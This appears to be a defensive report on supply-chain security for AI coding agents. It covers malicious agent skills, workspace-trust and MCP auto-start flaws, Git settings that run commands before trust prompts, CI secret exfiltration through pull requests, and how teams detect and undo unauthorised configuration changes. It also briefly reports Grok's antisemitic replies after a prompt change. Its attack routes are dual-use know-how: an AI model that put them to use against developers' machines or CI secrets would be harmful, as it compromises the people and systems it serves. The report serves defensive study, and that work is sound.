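*MalSkills* (2026) applied a different detection method to roughly 150,000 skills. It flagged 620, and reviewers with security experience confirmed 400 of them as malicious. Reviewers did not confirm the other 220, so a registry can't just delete everything a scanner flags. Of the confirmed skills, 262 were in three registries that claimed to run security checks, including ClawHub, a large marketplace for skills. The researchers had reported all 400 but were still waiting for the platforms to confirm them.

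These are minimum counts, since both methods could miss malicious skills. They also don't measure the danger to a typical user, which depends on how many people install each skill. Someone who picked 20 skills at random from a collection where one in 630 was malicious would have about a 3% chance of getting at least one malicious skill. In practice, users are more likely to pick popular skills, which may have had more scrutiny, though an attacker can also try to make a malicious skill look popular.

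According to *MalSkillBench* (2026), the harmful part of a skill may be in the description that helps the agent select it, in the instructions, or in a script that comes with them. A team that inspects only the scripts would miss a hostile description. Ben's agent could read that description even if he never uses the skill, because agents such as Claude Code load the descriptions of installed skills at the start of a session.

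Most marketplaces have many small publishers. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) studied 6,309 skill listings from two marketplaces and found 2,392 publishers. Half had only one listing in the sample, and the largest had 266. A developer who installs ten of these skills may be trusting nearly ten people or companies, most of whom have little other published work to judge them by. An honest publisher might later sell the project, lose control of the account or accept a helper like Jia Tan, and a scan at installation can't rule out any of these.

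### When to take an update

Pinning delays good updates as well as bad ones, as happened with GitHub's safer checkout step. According to GitHub, its Dependabot service, which proposes updates and warns about known flaws, sends no alerts for vulnerable actions pinned to a hash. A team that pins actions this way needs another way to hear about security flaws, and someone has to review each new version before changing the pin. Since August 2025, administrators have been able to require full hashes for every action (GitHub (2025)).

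One compromise is to wait before accepting a new release, so that others have time to find problems. Trivy's maintainers removed the malicious version's tag about five hours after its release, so a one-day wait would have kept it out. But Homebrew, which distributes software to Mac and Linux users, had accepted that version about 70 minutes after the release, automatically, once its tests passed. The xz backdoor stayed unnoticed for nearly five weeks, so a wait of a few days wouldn't have helped. Waiting also leaves a team exposed when the new version repairs a flaw that attackers already know about, so urgent fixes need an exception.

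### More readers as well as more writers

Open projects let more people propose changes, but also let more people inspect them. Freund had no position in the xz project, but he found its backdoor by tracing a slow login to its cause, which he could do because he could read the code. In AISI's test, a member of the public examined the malicious code. Researchers could scan tens of thousands of skills only because publishers had put them online. If a company keeps its agent's prompts and tools private, fewer strangers can propose changes, but nobody outside the company can warn it about a bad change.

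Public access doesn't guarantee that anyone reviews the code, though. The disguised test files sat unnoticed in the xz repository for weeks, and Freund started from a symptom rather than a code review. Attention also goes mostly to popular projects. *Beyond Maliciousness* left the most popular skills out of its sample because they were already under scrutiny. Moderately popular skills have enough users to matter, but perhaps nobody reads every update.

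Open agent instruction files are easier to inspect than compiled software because they are ordinary text. Someone who can't judge a compression library may still notice a strange sentence in a skill. Users of a remote tool server lose this advantage because they see only what the server sends them, and the operator can send different text to different people. If the publisher also offers the server's source code, a team can run its own copy at a pinned version. The team then has to install updates itself, but it can read each change before its agents load it.

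## What does an agent check before it loads a changed configuration?

When a changed file reaches a developer's machine, the harness can still block it from loading. Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and several other coding agents rely on workspace trust, in which a user approves a folder once and the agent can then load the configuration in it. This helps developers when they open an unfamiliar project, but protects them much less when someone later changes a project they have already approved.

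### How workspace trust works

Suppose Ana clones `shop` onto a new laptop and starts Claude Code in that folder. The harness has no saved approval for the folder, so it prompts her to confirm that she trusts the project. If she declines, she can't use Claude Code there. If she accepts, the harness loads the project's settings, including its hooks and MCP server declarations, and saves her approval so that it won't prompt her again the next time she starts Claude Code there.

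*Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, a study of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI by the security company Mindgard, found that such an approval also covers every later version of the project's configuration, whoever wrote it. If Ana trusts the folder in January, a contractor who joins in July can change what her agent loads without triggering a new approval prompt. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, because the program checks something once and keeps using it after it may have changed.

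An agent could tie the approval to something narrower than a folder. Suppose `.mcp.json` in `shop` declares a server called `tests`, and someone later changes the program it starts but keeps the name.

| What Ana approved | Does the new program start without asking her? | Where this applies |
|---|---|---|
| The folder | Yes | MCP servers in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI |
| A server named `tests` | Yes | MCP servers in the Cursor editor, until a fix in 2025 |
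| The exact declaration | No | MCP servers in Cursor since that fix, and in Visual Studio Code; hooks in Codex |

According to Mindgard, Cursor released its fix thirteen days after another security company disclosed the flaw. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) reports that since version 0.129.0, Codex has hashed each hook's definition and skipped the hook until the user reviews that exact definition.

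### The wording of four trust prompts

Users can only make a sensible decision about whether to trust a folder if they know what their approval will start. *TrustFall*, published by the security company Adversa AI in May 2026, compared the prompts of four command-line agents. Adversa researcher Rony Utevsky built a repository that declared an MCP server and included settings that approved it in advance. In all four agents, the server started as soon as the user accepted the trust prompt.

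| Agent | Does the prompt mention MCP servers? | Does it list them? | Default answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes, by name | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |

In each of them, users approve the project if they press Enter without reading. The server then runs as an ordinary program with all the user's permissions, before the model has done anything.

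Claude Code's prompt reads, "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" It also states that Claude Code will be able to read, edit and execute files in the folder, but an MCP server can read any file the user can, including login keys and files in other projects. Before version 2.1, the prompt included a warning that `.mcp.json` could run code, and users could trust the folder but turn off its MCP servers. Gemini CLI's prompt gives a careful user the most information, but an attacker can name a server `linter` regardless of what it does.

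Claude Code is stricter about some other settings. If a project's settings file would turn off permission prompts, Claude Code shows a second warning in red, with refusal as the default. It shows no second warning when the project's settings approve all of the project's own MCP servers. Adversa AI considers the servers more dangerous because they start without any decision by the model. Anthropic replied that the settings work on different surfaces, and that the red warning is an extra layer of defence on one of them.

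Anthropic declined the report because the attack was outside its threat model, the set of attacks it designs the product to resist. In its view, a user who accepts the prompt consents to the project's whole configuration. It had fixed a related flaw in October 2025, but that flaw let the server start before the user answered the prompt. Adversa AI doesn't dispute the threat model but argues that the prompt fails to tell users what they are agreeing to. The older prompt supports this argument because it included the warning that is now missing.

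Adversa AI recommends that Claude Code ignore these approvals when they come from a project's own files, and sees no legitimate reason to commit them. But the software company Conduction commits them so that agents working in the background don't get stuck at a prompt. Each of its repositories includes a settings file that approves all the project's MCP servers. As a result, anyone who can get a server declaration into one of those repositories can start a program on a colleague's machine. Adversa AI recommends that developers opt in through their own user settings instead. But user settings apply in every project, so a developer who approved all project servers there would also approve those in unfamiliar repositories. Approving only named servers reduces this risk, though an attacker could reuse an approved name.

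A permission prompt can also name the wrong file. The Hacker News' *GhostApproval Symlink Flaws Could Let Malicious Repos Run Code* (2026) describes tests of six coding assistants by the security company Wiz. Wiz used a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another file. Claude Code asked permission to edit `project_settings.json`, but the edit went to a file that runs whenever the user opens a terminal. Three of the six vendors have fixed the flaw. Anthropic disputes that this is a flaw, because the developer had trusted the folder and approved the edit, but current versions of Claude Code warn about symbolic links. Adversa AI describes a similar method for writing to an agent's settings after the user has trusted the folder.

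### No prompt in CI

A CI job has no user to answer a prompt. Adversa AI found that Anthropic's action for running Claude Code in a workflow skips the trust prompt and automatically enables the project's MCP servers. An attacker therefore only needs to add an `.mcp.json` file to a pull request, if the job checks out the pull request's files. When Adversa AI tested this on its own repository, its MCP server sent out the runner's environment variables, including a planted secret, within seconds of the workflow starting. Adversa AI tested this only with Claude Code.

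In the attempt on ambient-code, the model refused the attacker's instructions, and a tool allowlist was in place as a backup. Neither defense would help here, because the harness starts the server whether or not the model requests a tool. Loading the configuration from the base branch would help.

Adversa AI also suggests a check that fails when a pull request changes `.mcp.json`. The check has to finish before the agent's job begins. If both start together, a server defined in that file may read the job's secrets before the check fails.

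### A branch switch in a trusted folder

Outsiders can also run commands on a maintainer's machine through a pull request. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (August 2026) describes a maintainer who trusted their own repository months earlier. A stranger opens a pull request that adds an MCP server declaration. When the maintainer switches to that branch and starts Claude Code to help with the review, it runs the command in the declaration before the maintainer types anything. The researcher demonstrated this on a copy of Bootstrap, a popular toolkit for building websites, and found that it worked even when the user hadn't signed in to Claude Code. The Space Lab's *Anthropic Claude Code RCE Flaw Can Turn Pull Requests Into an Attack* names the researcher as Kevin Breen.

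In `shop`, Chloe can therefore run a program on Ben's laptop if he checks out her pull request and opens the agent. Branch protection doesn't prevent this, because she doesn't need him to merge anything.

Published accounts differ on whether declaring the server in `.mcp.json` is enough. Breen's branch needed only that file, whereas Adversa AI's attack on a developer's machine also used a settings file to approve the server. They may have tested different versions, or the machine may have had saved approvals. The difference matters little in practice, because Chloe could put both files in the same pull request.

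Anthropic answered that Claude Code was working as designed, because trust in a folder covers the repository's configuration and anything the user later checks out there, including other branches. The company compared this to Visual Studio Code, which also doesn't repeat its trust prompt after a developer pulls changes or switches branches.

Mindgard had reported much the same behaviour to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in February 2026. In its reports, the changes arrive when a developer pulls the latest version of a project. Anthropic and OpenAI closed the reports as informative, a label for reports they don't treat as security flaws, and Google closed the one it received as intended behaviour.

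### Should trust cover later changes?

Anthropic argued to Mindgard that users should rely on normal development practices such as pull requests and code review. That is a fair answer for changes that somebody has reviewed and merged, but a weak one for the case Breen describes, where the maintainer opened the branch in order to review it. A careful maintainer could read the configuration on GitHub's website before checking out the branch, but would have to know that this matters.

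The comparison with Visual Studio Code only partly supports Anthropic. The editor does keep trusting the folder, but users must separately confirm that they trust an MCP server when they add it or change its configuration, according to Microsoft documentation quoted by Mindgard. A developer using that editor would therefore see a prompt about the new server that a Claude Code user would not.

OpenAI objected that developers who see too many prompts start to approve them without reading them, and that several tools might each prompt for the same change. Mindgard replied that MCP server declarations and hooks rarely change once a project is set up, so most developers would see no extra prompts in an ordinary week. Neither side has published measurements.

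How many prompts appear would depend on which files the check covers. Zarzycki found that projects had edited most of their instruction files, so a check that included `CLAUDE.md` would interrupt people often. Mindgard's proposal mostly avoids this by covering the files that can start programs:

1. When the user trusts a folder, the harness computes a hash of each of these files, and of any scripts they refer to.
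2. It stores the hashes with the approval.
3. At the start of each session, it computes the hashes again and compares them.
4. If one has changed, it shows the user what changed and who committed it, and doesn't start the affected programs without a new approval.

Breen proposes a similar check, which would have warned his maintainer that `.mcp.json` had changed since they trusted the folder. The inconvenience seems small for developers who stay on one branch, but those who switch between branches with different configurations would see more prompts unless the harness stored every version they had approved. According to Mindgard, Codex already computes a fingerprint of a project's configuration but doesn't use it to withdraw an old approval.

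### What a content check can miss

A hash can show that a file is the one a user approved, but the file may run other code that has changed. Datadog Security Labs points out that Codex's review of hooks covers only their definitions. If a definition runs `scripts/setup.sh`, someone can rewrite the script without changing the definition. Mindgard's version would catch this, because it also covers scripts that the configuration refers to. It still wouldn't catch a new release of a package that an MCP server declaration downloads by name, so the team would have to pin the package to a specific release.

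Attackers can also look for a route that the check doesn't cover. Codex reviews changed hooks but not changed MCP servers, so Datadog's researchers used an MCP server. In Claude Code, they used a project setting that controls where the computer looks for programs. When Claude Code called Git at the start of a session, it ran a program named `git` from inside the repository. That program then called the real Git so that nothing seemed wrong. A hash of the settings file would reveal that the setting had been added, but not that the program was later replaced, unless the harness also checked the folder named in the setting.

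Datadog concludes that no list of files or settings will be complete, and that people should treat trusting a project like running its setup script. It advises opening unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment without valuable credentials. Ben could review Chloe's pull request this way too, but he would have to set up the environment first. A prompt about changed files is less thorough but easier to use every day.

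### Git settings that ran before the prompt

Workspace trust can't protect a user if the harness runs something from the project before the user has answered the trust prompt. On 1 September 2026, Manifold Security, another security company, published eight flaws in seven coding agents, several of which had this problem. *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026) describes the disclosure in detail.

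Each copy of a repository contains a folder named `.git`, which holds the project's history and a file of Git settings. One setting, `core.fsmonitor`, names a command that helps Git find changed files quickly. Git runs that command whenever a program checks the repository's status, and coding agents check it when they start, to tell the model which branch it is on. An attacker who could edit the settings file could therefore run a command when the agent started. The command ran outside the agent's sandbox, and the permission rules didn't apply to it.

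An ordinary clone is safe because Git writes a new settings file instead of copying the old one. The attacker has to deliver the whole folder, for instance as a zip archive or through a shared drive. The settings file never appears in a pull request, so no code owner can review it. If a company keeps project folders on a shared drive, anyone who can write to that drive can change the settings file, even without a role in the repository.

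In *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it*, Heaton (2026) reports that the command ran before the user accepted the trust prompt in Claude Code and Hermes Agent, before the user logged in to Qwen Code, and at the first keystroke in Grok Build. VulnCheck's *Hermes Agent 0.18.2* instead describes a command that ran in Hermes Agent once the user sent a message.

| Agent | Status of the flaw |
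|---|---|
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.131.0 |
| Goose | Fixed in version 1.44.0 |
| Cursor CLI | Fixed |
| Claude Code, at startup | Fixed in version 2.1.196 |
| Claude Code, through its cloud review command | Open in version 2.1.252 on 1 September |
| Hermes Agent | Open in version 0.21.0 on 1 September, then fixed in the source code |
| Qwen Code | Open in version 0.22.3 on 1 September |
| Grok Build | Open in version 1.0.13 on 1 September |

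The fix for Hermes Agent is recorded in OSV's *Hermes Agent 0.18.2* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, last updated on 5 September. It is unclear whether vendors have since fixed the other open cases. Heaton found no reports of attackers using any of the eight.

Visual Studio Code fixed the same problem in 2021 by not running Git commands until the user had trusted the folder. Anthropic made a similar change to Claude Code in November 2025, but Manifold found the old behaviour again in version 2.1.193. Paddo thinks the later repair is fragile because it removes dangerous Git settings each time Claude Code calls Git, so any new feature that calls Git needs the same protection, as the cloud review command did. Paddo later put a harmless command in `core.fsmonitor` and found that version 2.1.259 didn't run it at startup, but he did not test the cloud review command.

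GitLab's *DeepSeek-Reasonix* (2026) describes another example of that fragility in DeepSeek-Reasonix Studio, a desktop program for working with coding agents. The program blocked several dangerous Git settings but missed one that Git selects separately for each file. Its developers fixed this in version 2.21.0. GitLab says several widely used coding agents have flaws of the same kind, which it hasn't yet described in full.

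Turning `core.fsmonitor` off in personal Git settings, as Heaton advises, doesn't block the attack, because a repository's own settings override a user's. A value set on the command line overrides both. When grith, a company that sells a security tool for coding agents, tested the attack with the setting blanked on each call to Git, the attacker's command didn't run. Developers who receive a project as an archive can also read its `.git/config` file before opening an agent in it, or ask for a link and clone the project instead.

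A normal clone can also trigger this kind of flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* reports that when a user started Cursor's command-line agent in a separate working copy, the agent ran a setup command from a file in the repository before showing the trust prompt. Cursor moved the command behind the prompt three days after Manifold reported the flaw, but closed the report as informative. The command still runs outside the sandbox after the user accepts the prompt.

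### Centrally managed settings

A hostile repository can also exploit the order of priority among an agent's settings files. It can include its own `.claude/settings.local.json`, which outranks the developer's user file, so the developer can't reliably block the project's MCP servers from the user file.

Managed settings override those in any repository file. A company's administrators can write them in Anthropic's online console or use device-management software to put a settings file on each machine. According to Adversa AI, the two methods can't be combined, and Anthropic considers the file more secure because the operating system can stop users from editing it. An individual developer can also create the same file on their own machine.

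Adversa AI recommends using managed settings to turn off automatic approval of project MCP servers. If the managed file sets `enableAllProjectMcpServers` to false, that value applies even when a repository sets it to true in both its shared and local files, so the project can't approve all its own servers. The company also recommends managed lists of approved servers and permission rules. Since Claude Code merges most lists, administrators should test whether a project can still add entries to them.

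Few companies seem to use this protection. Alex Polyakov of Adversa AI told Help Net Security that his company had not often seen secure managed settings (*One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*). That is one vendor's impression, but setting them up takes someone who knows which configuration keys matter, and many small teams have no such person.

Codex has a similar central level, but treats changed hooks differently.

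| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Central control | Managed settings, which outrank every other level | A file of requirements that project settings can't override |
| Someone changes a hook in a trusted project | It loads without a new review | Codex skips it until the user reviews the new definition |
| Someone changes an MCP server in a trusted project | It starts without a new review | It starts without a new review |

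A company that uses Claude Code therefore has more reason to restrict project hooks centrally. With either agent, a company has to choose MCP servers centrally if it doesn't want each project to choose its own.

Teams can also keep a server's declaration out of the project. According to Anthropic, Claude Code stores declarations for a single user in `~/.claude.json`, in that person's home folder, where a pull request can't change them. Each developer then has to add the server separately, and someone has to tell them when its command changes.

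A central settings file on developers' laptops doesn't reach a temporary CI runner unless the company installs it there too. Managed permission rules also wouldn't have stopped the Git flaws.

### Administrators are insiders too

Suppose three IT administrators manage the settings for the company with 40 developers, and they block all project MCP servers except two. Developers can then no longer add another server by changing a repository, even with a code owner's approval. But each administrator may be able to change what every developer's agent loads, in every project, without a pull request.

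The developers might not see such a change either. Codex asks users to review only hooks outside the managed configuration, so a hook that an administrator adds to that configuration can run without each user approving its definition. This is useful when the hook is a security check that nobody should be able to decline, but it also means that someone who takes over one administrator's account could run a command on 40 machines.

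How much new power this gives someone depends on how the settings are delivered. People who run the company's device-management software can usually install programs on every laptop already, so a settings file adds little to what they can do. The online console may give the same reach to people who don't otherwise manage the laptops, such as a team leader who looks after the company's Anthropic subscription. The company should therefore check who has administrator rights in the console before putting security rules there.

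The administrators can also submit their own changes for a second person's approval. As with the support chatbot's prompt, they could keep the managed file in a repository and have an automated job install each approved version, as long as the company also restricts who can edit the job or use the device-management software.

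## How can an unauthorised change be noticed, traced and undone?

Someone with enough access can get past most of these controls, so a team must also be able to find a bad change afterwards. Suppose the company with 40 developers discovers a hook in `.claude/settings.json` that nobody remembers adding. The team needs to know who made the change, whether anyone reviewed it, and whether the agents now running use the reviewed version. Each question needs its own evidence. For example, two people may have approved the file in the repository while the agents run a different version.

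### Who made the change

Each commit names an author, but Git lets people set that name themselves, as GitHub's *Displaying verification statuses for all of your commits* explains. The commit that added the hook may therefore carry Eli's name even if he never saw it. In the Trivy attack, someone forged a commit in a real maintainer's name. According to BoostSecurity, the attacker also scattered cosmetic changes through the file to hide the harmful ones.

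A signed commit is stronger evidence. Eli signs with a private key that only he should have, and GitHub marks the commit "Verified" if the signature matches a public key on his account. GitHub's *About commit signature verification* describes some limits. GitHub saves the result of its first check, so the mark stays even after Eli revokes a stolen key or leaves the company. GitHub also signs commits made on its website, so a thief logged in as Eli can probably produce a verified commit without his key. A missing mark doesn't prove an attack, because GitHub's "rebase and merge" method rewrites the commits and drops their verification.

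The organisation's audit log records which account acted, regardless of the name on the commit. According to GitHub's *Reviewing the audit log for your organization*, entries include the action, the repository, the time, the country and, for actions outside the website, how the person authenticated. Owners can search for every action taken with a particular access token, or for actions by Copilot. The log also covers branch protection, so it should show if an administrator switched off the review rule, merged the hook and switched the rule back on.

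GitHub keeps most of these events for 180 days, but keeps Git events such as pushes for only seven. If the company finds the hook after two weeks, it will have a record of the push only if someone saved a copy elsewhere. Exported Git events also leave out merges made in a browser, so investigators have to look those up in the pull requests. Only organisation owners can read the log, and they are among the few people who can change the agent on their own, so the company could send a copy to a system the owners don't control.

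This evidence doesn't show whether Eli, a thief or Eli's own agent used his account to make the change, or why. Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to trace every consequential agent action to a human and contest it afterwards, but they found few documented deployments that reliably allow this end to end. To learn about intent, the company has to talk to Eli, examine his laptop and read any record his agent kept of the session.

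### Whether anyone reviewed it

The pull request shows who approved the hook, but not whether GitHub was enforcing the review rule at the time. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry standard, sets out what evidence a hosting service should keep that such rules were enforced. Version 1.2, which SLSA lists as current, has four levels for source code, and SLSA's *Source* defines them as follows.

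| Level | Requirement | What a team can establish about an agent file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the files in version control | Exactly which version it is looking at |
| 2 | Keep an unbroken history, and record each change to a branch as it happens | Who changed the file and when |
| 3 | Enforce the organisation's own rules without a break, and record them | Which rules applied to the change |
| 4 | Require two trusted people to agree to every change on protected branches | That no one person made the change alone |

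At level 3, a rule counts only from the first change made while it was on. If an administrator switches off the review rule to merge the hook, that starting point resets, so anyone who checks the evidence can see the gap.

Level 4 is stricter than requiring one approval on GitHub. If Ana proposes a change to `shop`, Ben's approval is enough, because both are trusted. If Chloe proposes it, Ana and Ben both have to approve. Her README correction, which Ben merged alone, would have needed Ana's approval too, though Ana might also have taken it for ordinary documentation. Reviewers also have to approve the final version, including anything added during the review. But SLSA only recommends that they consider security, so level 4 is evidence that two people agreed to a change, not that they read it carefully.

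An organisation can also permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from review. SLSA gives Dependabot as an example, and requires that no single person be able to influence the robot's identity or code. Whether a coding agent qualifies is debatable, because an employee who can't change the agent's code alone may still be able to steer it with a prompt, and the definition doesn't mention prompts. A team that wants two people behind every change should probably not exempt such an agent.

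The hosting service must issue a summary stating the level of each version of the source. A version without a summary counts as level 0, however careful the team was. The specification lists values for this summary only up to level 3, perhaps by oversight, so it's unclear how a service would report level 4.

### What a build attestation proves

A company may ship a chatbot's prompt inside a software package. A build attestation is a signed statement that links the package to the repository, workflow and commit it came from. The company can use it to trace the running chatbot to a commit, then look up who approved that commit. In January 2026 GitHub added a page that lists an organisation's packages with their attestations and deployment history (GitHub, *Strengthen your supply chain with code-to-cloud traceability and SLSA Build Level 3*, 2026).

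GitHub's *Artifact attestations* warns that producing an attestation has no security benefit unless someone verifies it, and that an attestation doesn't guarantee a package is secure. On 11 May 2026, for example, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a set of libraries for building websites, according to CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack*. The malicious versions had valid attestations that named the correct repository and workflow.

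SLSA's *Mini Shai Hulud* (2026) traces the attack on TanStack to a pull request from a fork. The pull request started a job that could write to a cache of saved files, which the release job later reused. The release job then ran the attacker's code, which published the packages with the job's own credential. Keeping the release job's cache separate from jobs that outsiders can start would have blocked this route. TanStack learned of the attack from an outside researcher about 20 minutes after the packages appeared. It had no alerts for its own releases, according to devtake's *TanStack npm supply chain postmortem*.

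### Comparing the approved files with the loaded ones

A coding agent usually reads its configuration straight from a folder, so there is no build to attest. The company can instead compare the files' hashes with those of the version the team reviewed. Mindgard's proposed check uses a different baseline, which is what one user trusted earlier.

1. When a code owner approves the agent files, an automated job computes a hash of each one and saves the list.
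2. When a developer starts the agent, a launcher that the company has installed computes the hashes of the files the agent is about to load.
3. If the two lists differ, the launcher reports the difference and doesn't start the agent.

Suppose Dana starts Claude Code in the `api` folder after switching to a colleague's branch. The hashes here are invented and shortened.

| File | Approved | About to load | Result |
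|---|---|---|---|
| `CLAUDE.md` | 7c1e | 7c1e | Same |
| `README.md`, which `CLAUDE.md` imports | a40b | a40b | Same |
| `.mcp.json` | 5b77 | 5b77 | Same |
| `.claude/settings.json` | 19d2 | e85f | Changed |
| `api/CLAUDE.md` | none | c063 | Never approved |

The launcher stops the agent before the changed settings can start a hook. Checking only the four approved files would have missed the fifth, so the launcher has to check everywhere the harness looks for configuration. The check can't be a hook in the same repository, because whoever changes the settings could delete it. The saved list also has to be stored where people who edit the agent files can't write to it.

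The launcher should accept only the current list. Otherwise someone could bring back an old version with an allow rule that the team has since removed as too broad. The restriction will sometimes stop developers who haven't updated their copy.

| What happened | Does the check catch it? |
|---|---|
| Eli pushed a hook to an unprotected branch, and Dana switched to that branch | Yes |
| An agent rewrote `AGENTS.md` on Ben's laptop | Yes, at the next launch |
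| A code owner overlooked a harmful line and approved it | No, because the harmful version is the approved one |
| The chief executive ordered the change, and a code owner approved it | No, for the same reason |
| The publisher of an unpinned MCP server released a malicious version | No, because the declaration in `.mcp.json` is unchanged |
| The agent read hostile instructions in a web page or an issue | No, because the text arrived after the check |

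The comparison therefore shows only whether the agent is using the reviewed version, which was the third question. Personal files are harder to cover because developers change their local settings whenever they permanently approve a command. The company would have to either interrupt developers constantly or exempt those files, even though an exempt file can still contain a harmful entry.

For a chatbot, the company should hash both the prompt file and the text that the server sends to the model, because a hash of the file alone will miss instructions that other software adds later. The server may add the date or the user's name to that text, so the check has to leave those parts out.

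### Grok, July 2025

In July 2025, two months after the unauthorised change, Grok posted antisemitic replies on X. xAI said in a statement that other software had caused them. The Dutch-language page *Groks instructies* reproduces the statement, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes part of it.

At about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code that ran before the Grok bot on X. The update unexpectedly added old instructions to the bot's prompt. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. xAI found that these instructions led Grok to repeat and reinforce hateful views already in a conversation.

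xAI staff noticed bad replies on the morning of 8 July and switched the bot off at about 3:13 PM, at least three hours later. By then, the update had been live for about 16 hours. xAI identified the harmful lines by experimenting with the instructions, deleted the added text, and retested the bot on simulations of the posts that had triggered the bad replies. It also promised to publish the new prompt.

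In its statement, xAI didn't say who made the update or whether anyone reviewed it. It described the effect as unintended, so someone authorised to change the code may have caused it by accident. If xAI's account is right, a hash of the reviewed prompt file could have matched throughout those 16 hours, but a hash of the text sent to the model would have differed as soon as the update went live.

### Does publishing prompts help?

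xAI had been publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub since May, so members of the public could in principle have looked for the instructions there. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that the politically incorrect line was absent from the repository's history. Anyone who had read every published version would have had no warning of it.

The line's absence doesn't prove that xAI hid it, since xAI's own account, that separate code added old text, would also explain the absence. Willison called xAI's manual publishing of prompts inadequate and suggested updating the repository automatically whenever a new prompt went live. That would prevent forgotten updates, but it would have caught the July change only if the automated job published the final text, including any text added by other code.

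Publishing the prompt change worked better a week later. Grok 4 had been searching for the views of xAI or Elon Musk when users asked for its opinion. xAI changed the prompt and published the commit, which included a new line telling the model to rely on its own analysis (Willison, 2025). Outsiders could compare the change with the reason xAI gave for it.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), xAI was still regularly releasing its prompts in November 2025. In September 2026, xAI updated other repositories on GitHub, but its page listed the last update to `grok-prompts` as 18 November 2025. Grok's prompts may have stayed the same for almost ten months, but it seems more likely that xAI stopped publishing the changes. Either way, the repository is poor evidence of Grok's current prompt.

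In April 2026, Willison (2026) described Anthropic as the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts of its chat products. He converted Anthropic's archive of these prompts into a series of commits to make the changes between versions easier to read. The Future of Life Institute cites his earlier finding that the archive omits the descriptions of the model's tools.

Users can't reliably check a published prompt by asking the chatbot which prompt it is using. Willison's post began with a report that Grok 4 Heavy refused to reveal its prompt. He later added that the apparent refusal might be a display fault. He also added that a prompt another user had extracted might be the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, which the model could have retrieved through a search.

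### Undoing the change

The company can restore the old settings file with a new commit, but an attacker who still has a working credential can put the hook back. Trivy's maintainers replaced their credentials on 1 March 2026 after an earlier break-in but missed some, according to Aqua Security's *Trivy supply chain attack*, and the attacker returned on 19 March. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* adds that the replacement took a few days, during which the attacker could have used a still-valid token to read the new credentials. It is safer to simultaneously revoke every credential the attacker might have before issuing new ones, even if builds stop for a while.

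The attacker moved 76 of the 77 version tags on Trivy's GitHub action, according to Aqua, one more than the early analysis gave. According to Fluid Attacks' *Use of software with malware In github.com/aquasecurity/trivy*, the remaining tag, 0.35.0, stayed in place because the maintainers had turned on GitHub's protection against altering releases before they published that version. SLSA requires teams to stop anyone from moving or deleting tags.

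The company should also leave the bad commit in the history. SLSA allows teams to erase history only for legal or privacy reasons, partly because erasing a commit changes the hash of every later commit, and users who had pinned one of those commits might no longer be able to find it. Erasing the bad commit would also remove evidence, and the hook would remain in other copies of the repository.

| Where the change may remain | What removes it |
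|---|---|
| Other branches of the repository | Merging the correction into them, or deleting them |
| Agent sessions already running | Ending them and starting new ones |
| Programs that the hook started | Stopping them and checking the machine for anything they installed |
| Developers' home folders and the agent's saved notes | Checking each machine |
| Released products | Withdrawing the version and getting users to update |
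| Forks | The fork's owner merging the correction |

After someone corrects `CLAUDE.md`, running sessions need a restart because the agent may keep following the version it loaded when it started. A new session is safer than a resumed one, since the old conversation may still contain the harmful text.

Withdrawing a release doesn't remove it from machines that already have it, so AWS also told customers to delete the compromised version of Amazon Q. Attackers may also publish more compromised versions after the cleanup. Aqua released safe versions of Trivy on 20 March. *Trivy compromised second time poisoned release* (Robert, 2026) reports that on 22 March two more packages with signs of the malware appeared on Docker Hub, a site for sharing ready-to-run software. Neither had a matching release on GitHub, so comparing the two sites would have exposed them.

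Ana and Ben can publish a notice with the bad commit's hash and the affected versions, so that maintainers of forks, such as Chloe with `shop-plus`, know what to correct and can tell their own users to update. If the commit had a valid signature, GitHub will show it as verified in the forks too.
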